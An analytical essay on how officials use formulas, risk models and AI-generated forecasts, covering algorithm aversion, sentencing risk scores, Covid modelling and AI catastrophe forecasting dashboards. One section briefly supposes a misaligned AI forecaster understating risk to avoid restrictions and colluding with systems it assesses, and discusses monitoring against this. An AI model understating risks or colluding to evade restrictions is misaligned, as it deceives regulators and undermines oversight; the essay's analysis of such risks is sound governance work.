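Psychologists have long compared experts with formulas that predict the same outcomes. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did about as well or better in the rest. People tend to be good at collecting information and worse at combining it. For example, a doctor may notice a symptom that a formula needs as an input, but then give it too much weight.

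People may refuse to use a formula even when it predicts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as admissions officers and predict how real business students had ranked in their class. Some participants first did 15 practice rounds and saw how far off their own predictions, a formula's predictions or both had been. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the formula's, at $1 for each of ten predictions within five percentiles of the truth. The formula would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own predictions $1.38, but participants who had seen the formula's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

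Across the five studies in the paper, people who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to bet on the formula, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. The same thing happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, where they were off by about eight places and the formula by about four. Confidence in the formula fell after people saw its mistakes, from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale in the first study. Seeing a person's larger mistakes didn't consistently reduce confidence in that person.

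*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, argues that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's, although it also cites studies in which people trusted friends over software to recommend books and jokes. Whether people have seen the algorithm fail may explain part of the disagreement. In the admissions study, participants who had seen no results were more confident in the formula than in themselves.

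Military training doesn't seem to make people better at accepting good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US military academy at West Point rejected correct algorithmic advice 44.4% of the time, compared with 45.1% for the general public. The measure counts every failure to follow correct advice, so some participants may have made a mistake without distrusting the algorithm.

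### Judges with risk scores

Laboratory participants have little at stake and only one goal, accuracy. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges who received a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending when sentencing people for serious crimes. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores, but appeared to use the scores less over time.

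The scores produced no detectable improvement in public safety. Stevenson (2021), summarising the research, noted that they also didn't reduce the number of people in prison, although judges were explicitly told that this was the purpose. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had other aims. For example, a judge might want to be lenient towards a 19-year-old even if young people are more likely to reoffend. Nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether a judge fully accepted the forecast but chose to be lenient, or mistakenly believed that the score was too high.

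Stevenson also found racial disparities in the scores and in how judges applied them, so leaving the final decision to a person didn't remove the disparities.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of ten points, that is a loss of about two points.

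The average covers two very different situations. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the same AI accuracy led to opposite results.

| Accuracy | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying birds |
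| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People advised by AI | 69% | 90% |
| Best possible, if mistakes are independent | 88% | 95% |

The bottom row, which isn't from the experiments, shows how often at least one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right. This is the accuracy somebody could reach by always knowing which one to trust. In both tasks, it is about 14 or 15 percentage points above the better of the two. People working with the AI scored nine points above the better of the two with the birds and four points below it with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI.

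*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes the result more convincing. However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI on its own. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

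The later of the two analyses found better results where people and AI did different parts of the task, and larger gains over people alone where the AI explained its answers. Neither factor made a significant difference in the earlier one. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a possible reason for the mixed results on explanations. Its reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the earlier analysis found that explanations were associated with gains when participants also learned whether their answers were right, and with losses when they didn't. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive to people who never find out it was wrong. This evidence is tentative because it comes from comparing different experiments, and few researchers have varied feedback directly.

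### From repeated decisions to rare catastrophes

These results apply only partly to AI catastrophes. The formula in the admissions study used data on hundreds of past students, whereas a model of loss of control rests mostly on experts' estimates. An official who rejects the model's result is therefore choosing one human judgement over another, but the model may still combine the experts' estimates better than a person would.

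A bigger problem is that regulators may get little feedback. Participants in the admissions study got 15 results within a 20-minute experiment, while a regulator may never learn whether a 2% estimate of catastrophe was too high. Officials' changes to a model's estimates will tend to help if they are better judges than the model, as the people classifying birds were, and to do harm if they are worse, as the people reading hotel reviews were. Without feedback, the regulator can't tell which is the case.

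The admissions study also suggests that officials could trust some risk models too little and others too much. A model of ordinary cybercrime will make visible mistakes every year, and officials may abandon it even if their own guesses are worse. Nobody will see a model of human extinction make a mistake, so officials may keep trusting it, as people in the study trusted the untested formula. This is a guess, since the experiments didn't involve catastrophes.

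### British officials and epidemic models

The Covid-19 pandemic resembles an AI catastrophe more than sentencing does, because British officials had to act on models of an event that none of them had managed before. Their main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Hallett (2025) explains in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that SAGE gave advice but did not make policy. Modellers supplied estimates and compared scenarios, and ministers were supposed to decide.

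The early estimates rested on "sparse, messy evidence", according to *Chapter 5* of an official technical report. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. If infections double every three and a half days (an invented figure), a model that starts from a quarter of the true number is a week behind the epidemic.

The UK government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and modelling shows that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The Inquiry used this estimate to judge how officials had responded to models. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, because nobody can observe what would have happened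 with an earlier lockdown.

Politicians still made the decisions when they had models, and often went against the advice they received. In England, ministers lifted most Covid restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite a warning that this was high-risk, and imposed only weak ones that autumn despite further warnings. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, but waited 18 days to impose a two-week lockdown. Northern Ireland's ministers chose four weeks of restrictions when the advice was for six.

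But ministers told the public that they were "following the science". According to the Inquiry text in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), this gave the misleading impression that they were acting only on SAGE's advice, and may have contributed to threats and abuse against scientists. Decisions appeared to come from the models, which only supplied numbers, and voters could not easily tell which choices the politicians had made themselves.

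Two other failings would matter for AI. The government didn't clearly state its objectives, which limited how useful SAGE's advice could be. An epidemic model can compare policies by deaths, hospital admissions or days of school lost, but somebody has to decide which matters most. The Inquiry also found little evidence in any of the four nations that decision-makers received substantive economic modelling. They therefore had detailed estimates of how the virus might spread and harm people, but much poorer estimates of the restrictions' possible economic costs. An AI regulator with a good model of misuse and no estimate of a system's benefits would have the same difficulty.

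British officials got better at using scientific advice during the Covid-19 pandemic. For part of spring 2020, it was unclear how the science reached some ministerial groups. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that simpler structures followed in May and that officials gradually learned to ask better questions. They could learn partly because an epidemic produces new figures every day. An AI disaster might leave no time to learn, so officials would need to practise beforehand.

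### Human oversight as a safeguard

Governments often promise that a person will check an algorithm's recommendations. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this as American policymakers' default safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that call for such checks and concluded that people cannot do the checking expected of them.

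Green argues that such a policy can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that might have hesitated to adopt a flawed algorithm can make it look legitimate, without correcting it, by saying that a person will catch its errors. When errors get through, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

The experiments support part of this argument. People in the hotel review study made the AI's results worse, and judges' discretion didn't remove racial disparities. But the people classifying birds improved on the AI by 17 percentage points, so oversight can work where the overseer is good at the task. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and little time (listed in the Ford School's *In the Media*, 2025). Somebody who reviews 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, while a regulator that receives a few dozen AI risk models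 a year could give each one weeks. For the regulator, the lack of feedback is probably a greater obstacle than the lack of time.

Green proposes instead to move the main check from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one and present evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

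A regulator could easily produce some of this evidence for a risk model. It could set one success rate in the model to a tenth of its correct value and give the model to 20 officials to review. If only six of them noticed the error, the regulator would have little basis for counting their review as a safeguard. SaferAI ran this kind of test when it planted errors, but with only one specialist, who knew the subject far better than most officials would.

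### Who can argue with a model

Public approval means little if the public doesn't understand what it is approving. A formal model shifts power towards people who can read it. A minister who doesn't understand Bayesian networks has to rely on an adviser who does, and a company with ten modellers can answer every criticism from a charity with no modellers. Modellers may also settle political questions without meaning to, such as which unit of harm to use, because the choice looks technical.

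The usual defence of formal models is that people can contest an assumption once they can see it, whereas an expert's unwritten judgement gives them nothing specific to dispute. Suppose a government uses a model to decide whether to protect a bank or a rural clinic from AI-assisted attacks. The bank has a 5% chance of an attack that would cost $40 million, and the clinic has a 20% chance of one that would cost $3 million. The model ranks the bank first because its expected loss is $2 million, compared with $600,000 for the clinic.

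A patient doesn't need to understand the software to object that the model measures only money. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an attack that cuts 50,000 people off from their bank accounts, and a 20% chance of one that cuts 30,000 people off from their only clinic. The expected numbers of people cut off are 2,500 and 6,000, so the clinic comes first if the model counts people instead of money. If an official had announced only that the bank was the priority, the patient might never have learned why.

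The reply is convincing for assumptions like this one, which concern values or familiar facts. It is much weaker for technical choices that few citizens could challenge, such as whether to treat two steps of an attack as independent. It also fails if the model is secret. Governments could pay modellers to help charities and other groups that want to challenge an official estimate, just as some courts provide lawyers. They could also publish a short list, in ordinary language, of the assumptions that change the result most.

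During the pandemic, SAGE published its minutes and evidence, while the process for economic and social advice was much more opaque. The Inquiry recommends recruiting SAGE's experts openly and, according to East Devon Watch, extending the same transparency to other technical advice. The UK government has said it broadly agrees with the recommendations. These changes would let more specialists question a model, but most citizens would still depend on somebody to interpret it.

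### Working practices and the evidence for them

The practice with the most direct experimental support is to let officials adjust a model's output within limits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found that people abandon imperfect algorithms. Their three later studies, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), found that people will use such algorithms if they can modify the results even slightly. An agency might let officials change an estimate by up to 20% on their own authority and require a second opinion for larger changes. The studies used forecasting tasks with small payments, so they show that people are more willing to use a model they can adjust, but don't show that adjustment would improve a minister's decisions.

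Officials could also write down their own estimate before they see the model's. This should make it harder for them to drift towards the model's figure without noticing. None of the experiments described here tested this, but it takes a few minutes and gives the agency a record to learn from. Suppose an agency forecasts the number of serious AI-assisted attacks each quarter. After two years, the officials' first estimates have missed by 12 attacks on average, the model's forecasts by eight and the final figures, which officials adjusted from the model's, by ten. The adjustments have made the forecasts worse, so the agency should probably allow only smaller ones. If the final figures had missed by only six, the officials would seem to have information that the model lacks. With only eight quarters of data, though, luck could explain a difference of this size.

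Asking officials for written reasons when they depart from a model would address the problem that Stevenson and Doleac found with judges. "The estimate is too high because it ignores the new email filter" is a claim that others can check, while "the risk is worth taking because hospitals need this system" is a value judgement, for which the minister should answer to voters. The evidence for this practice is also indirect. It could backfire if only departures needed explaining, because busy officials would then have a reason to agree with the model. A regulator could avoid this by asking for reasons in every important case, including when the official accepts the estimate.

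Another option is for officials and outside experts to choose the scenarios and decide which harms count, then leave the multiplication to the model. This would fit the finding that people are better at collecting information than at combining it. But the evidence that dividing the work helps comes mainly from comparing experiments in *AutoAnalysis*, and those experiments could also differ in other ways.

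Experience from the pandemic supports two practices that no laboratory experiment has tested. Ministers should state their objectives before they ask for estimates, because SAGE's advice suffered when they didn't. The people who interpret a model should also be independent of the department whose policy depends on its results. In Northern Ireland, the chief medical officer advised ministers while holding policy and management responsibilities in the health department, and Hallett recommends making the post purely advisory. An AI regulator could likewise keep its modellers separate from any office that promotes the AI industry. The evidence for both practices comes from one emergency in one country, though it includes testimony from people who had to make decisions under pressure.

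## When AI systems produce the risk estimates

AI systems can now produce risk estimates. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the probabilities four leading AI systems give to an AI catastrophe, with new figures every week. Other researchers use AI systems to estimate the numbers in a risk model, as SaferAI did for eight of its nine cyber scenarios.

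### Four forecasters and a median

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible AI systems with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, and allows only one from each model family. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the first four: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each system runs its own web searches and gives its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, according to AIRO.

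AIRO's main question is whether AI will be the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Other questions cover catastrophes from any cause, AI-enabled human disempowerment, and the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. For these smaller harms, financial damage can meet the threshold instead of deaths. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which implies $2.2 million per death. The bioterrorism model discussed earlier used roughly $8 million per death, which would require a purely financial disaster to cause about $800 billion in damage to meet the same threshold.

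The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel of human experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers they gave to a similar question in May and June, including what they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow (AI is a capable assistant) or rapid (AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks).

| AI-caused catastrophe by the end of | AIRO | Experts | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid |
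| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 are higher than even the experts' figures that assume rapid progress, so different views of how fast AI will improve can't fully explain the gap. The experts also answered before the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the AI systems after it.

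AIRO's headline figures are unweighted medians, which can hide disagreement. For 2050, the median of the four forecasts was 6%, but they ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, and neither of those can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the forecasts were therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%, far above Opus 5's. The median would still have been 6% if Opus 5's forecast had been 0.1%.

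Each system also forecasts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, and the risk if the score is higher or lower than expected. When each system assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. As with the sprinkler in the garden network, this increase is the effect of seeing a high score, and holding the score down may have a different effect. The same caution applies to the preliminary forecasts conditional on policies in the institute's white paper.

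### What ForecastBench measures

The institute bases its case for trusting these forecasts partly on ForecastBench, its contest between AI systems and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The contest uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

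In July 2026, Cassi AI's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's platform questions. Its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs (p = 0.41), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The superforecasters also last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the different questions each answered. The institute acknowledges both limits and plans a new round of human forecasts this autumn.

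Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result. But its complaint that AI systems might be copying market prices has some outside support. ForecastBench gives every contestant the market price for each platform question. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

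ForecastBench's own baseline systems scored 51.5 without the market price, on an index where answering 50% to every question scores 50. They scored 68.1 when given the price, but repeating it would have scored 70.9. These baseline systems lack the tools that the leading entries use, so the best systems may need the price much less. AIRO's systems have no comparably informative price to use, because few traders will make bets that don't pay out until 2050.

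Narayanan and Kapoor's point that ordinary scores barely penalise exaggerated small risks also applies to AI forecasts. If the true chance of an event is 2% and a forecaster says 6%, the expected penalty is only (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' earlier lead at 0.017, about ten times as much. An AI system could therefore match them on ForecastBench while reporting every 2% risk as 6%.

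Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to the questions regulators need answered. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with the institute's staff, reports that a test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what will happen if a law passes. The experts thought the systems had probably improved since then but still trailed top superforecasters. The institute is using a strategy game, Freeciv, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real law. Long-term forecasts are even harder to test because a forecast for 2050 can't be scored until then.

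### AI systems on an expert panel

Within a risk model, an AI system answers narrower questions. Murray and colleagues estimate that a human panel needs up to a month of part-time work for each risk model. They instead give one language model five written profiles of cybersecurity experts, such as a specialist who stages attacks to test companies' defences. For each profile, the language model considers how an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task would help an attacker. It then sets a plausible range, checks it for over- and underconfidence, and settles on an estimate. The team averages the five estimates.

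In a technical report, Quarks and colleagues tested this method in four ways. The language model distinguished harder benchmark tasks from easier ones, its risk estimates rose with AI ability, and they changed sensibly when attackers or defenders were stronger. The estimates also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. These checks are useful, but an estimator that halved every probability could pass the first three, and the fourth doesn't show which group of experts was right.

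Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested AI panels by hiding one AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark and having the panel estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other scores. The panels' advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so it depended on prior information about particular systems.

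That could be a problem when little is known about a new system. On one benchmark, the largest errors came where the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the usual situation when a developer assesses its most capable system yet. The panels' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A Monte Carlo simulation that used such ranges without adjustment would understate the uncertainty.

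Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts, two on cyber risk and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The AI panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. The largest gaps were in long-range projections and open-ended counts. SaferAI's human experts also disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. In the ransomware study, researchers traced one gap to an ambiguous question with the help of the written rationales. They clarified the question, ran the AI panel again and got consistent estimates. However, agreement after a question is reworded is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt.

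### AI systems assessing AI systems

GPT-6 Astra is both one of AIRO's forecasters and one of the systems whose dangers AIRO is meant to track. A misaligned system might give low estimates to avoid restrictions, and a developer might train its system to be reassuring. The first results don't suggest either, since Astra gave the highest estimate for 2050. But if all four systems understated the risk, comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal it.

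The question matters more if the forecasts have legal force. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that an outside agency run AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. A developer would have to pause if the forecasters gave a high enough probability of disaster. To prevent collusion, the agency would use forecasters of different origins, hide their identities from the developers and monitor for communication between the forecasters and the systems under assessment. The AI forecasters would first have to perform well compared with human forecasters. AIRO uses forecasters from two companies and publishes their names. Publishing the names is reasonable while nothing depends on the forecasts, but a regulator would need systems from more companies.

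Circularity can also arise without bad intent. AI systems learn from what people have written about AI risk, and AIRO's systems can also search the web for it. They may find the expert panel's 2% and, in later weeks, AIRO's own 6%. Agreement between AIRO and the experts is therefore only weak evidence that either is right. One could withhold all published forecasts from the systems and see how much their answers change. Lorenz and Fritz ran a test of this kind when they removed names, and it would be worth repeating on AIRO.

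### Errors that averaging leaves in

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions. If n forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each forecaster's error has standard deviation σ, the average of four independent forecasts has an error with standard deviation of half σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that figure is 92% of σ, and averaging a thousand forecasts would only reduce it to 89%. Nobody has established the correlation for catastrophe forecasts, but AI systems that learn from much the same text presumably share many mistakes. Five profiles played by one language model probably share even more.

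Checking AI forecasts against human ones doesn't always expose an error, because people may make the same one. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year, so a regulator that checked its AI forecasts against those of superforecasters would still have missed the problem. In summer 2026, for example, these forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Some experts think the repeated underestimates may be one long run of bad luck, because AI's abilities tend to advance together.

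The obvious remedy is to choose forecasters whose past errors differ, even if some are slightly less accurate. AIRO's one-per-family rule is a small step toward this. ForecastBench publishes hundreds of thousands of resolved forecasts, so researchers could calculate how closely different systems' errors match on ordinary questions, though the errors might match more closely on questions about AI.

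### Steering the answer

The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that if an AI forecaster is instructed to assume that people who expect very fast AI progress are right, it raises its estimates on every AI question without really working out the implications. Changing the prompt could therefore shift every estimate on a dashboard. An agency that wanted a low figure could try 20 wordings and publish the lowest result, which would be much harder to do with a human panel.

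Fixing the question in advance would help. Abaluck would specify the assumed event, the size of the harm, the deadline, the region and the AI system's causal role as precisely as a betting contract. The agency could also run several reasonable wordings and publish the whole range, and it would need to run the same wording more than once. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (Financial Times, 23 September 2026) gave AIRO's 2050 estimate as under 5%, compared with 6% at launch. If a later run produced the lower figure, readers would need to know whether the systems had found new evidence or had given a different answer to the same question.

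Companies also change and withdraw their AI systems, so a regulator might be unable to reproduce an old estimate. It could instead use open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download and keep. Two of these, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, performed about as well as the leading commercial systems in Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests. That is encouraging for reproducibility, though a developer could still have trained a bias into the system.

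### Whether officials can act on the result

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that officials owe the public reasons also applies to these forecasts. Narayanan nonetheless advises the institute's expert panel, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Normal Tech's 2026 repost of their essay. Officials can examine AIRO's rationales, but a plausible rationale doesn't make the number right. A company whose product was blocked because of a forecast could also fairly ask who was responsible if the forecast was wrong.

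A regulator could reduce this problem by letting the forecast trigger an investigation and having people decide the outcome. Abaluck would have a human audit follow the pause. I would put the audit first unless the forecast were extreme, because a weekly forecast gives many opportunities for false alarms. Suppose random variation alone, independent from week to week, has a 1% chance of pushing the estimate over the limit in any week. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%. Requiring two consecutive weeks above the limit would reduce that chance to about 0.5%, but it wouldn't filter out a shared bias, which would persist from week to week.

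### Which estimates to hand over

The evidence for using AI estimates is strongest for narrow probabilities inside a risk model that people have built and can check. In SaferAI's ransomware model, a panel of AI systems could draft all 50 estimates each human expert has to make. The experts could then concentrate on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and any step where the AI systems disagree. When a new AI system came out, the panel could redo the estimates within a week, and the experts would only need to review those that changed.

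AI systems could also forecast quantities that will soon be known. The institute's experts expect the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. An agency could collect AI forecasts of the same figure, score them when the FBI reports and give more weight to the systems that did well. Harford thinks these smaller losses might reveal something about larger risks. The experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, so there may be mid-sized events to learn from. Accurate forecasts of those events would be only weak evidence of skill at predicting a catastrophe.

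The evidence doesn't support using AIRO's 6% to decide whether a developer is within a risk limit, or using AI forecasts alone to choose between laws. AI systems also shouldn't replace the people who write the scenarios. Harford recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider what form it would take, such as demand for laptops and game consoles. An AI system could likewise give an accurate probability of catastrophe without warning that a routine safety test might end with a break-in at another company.
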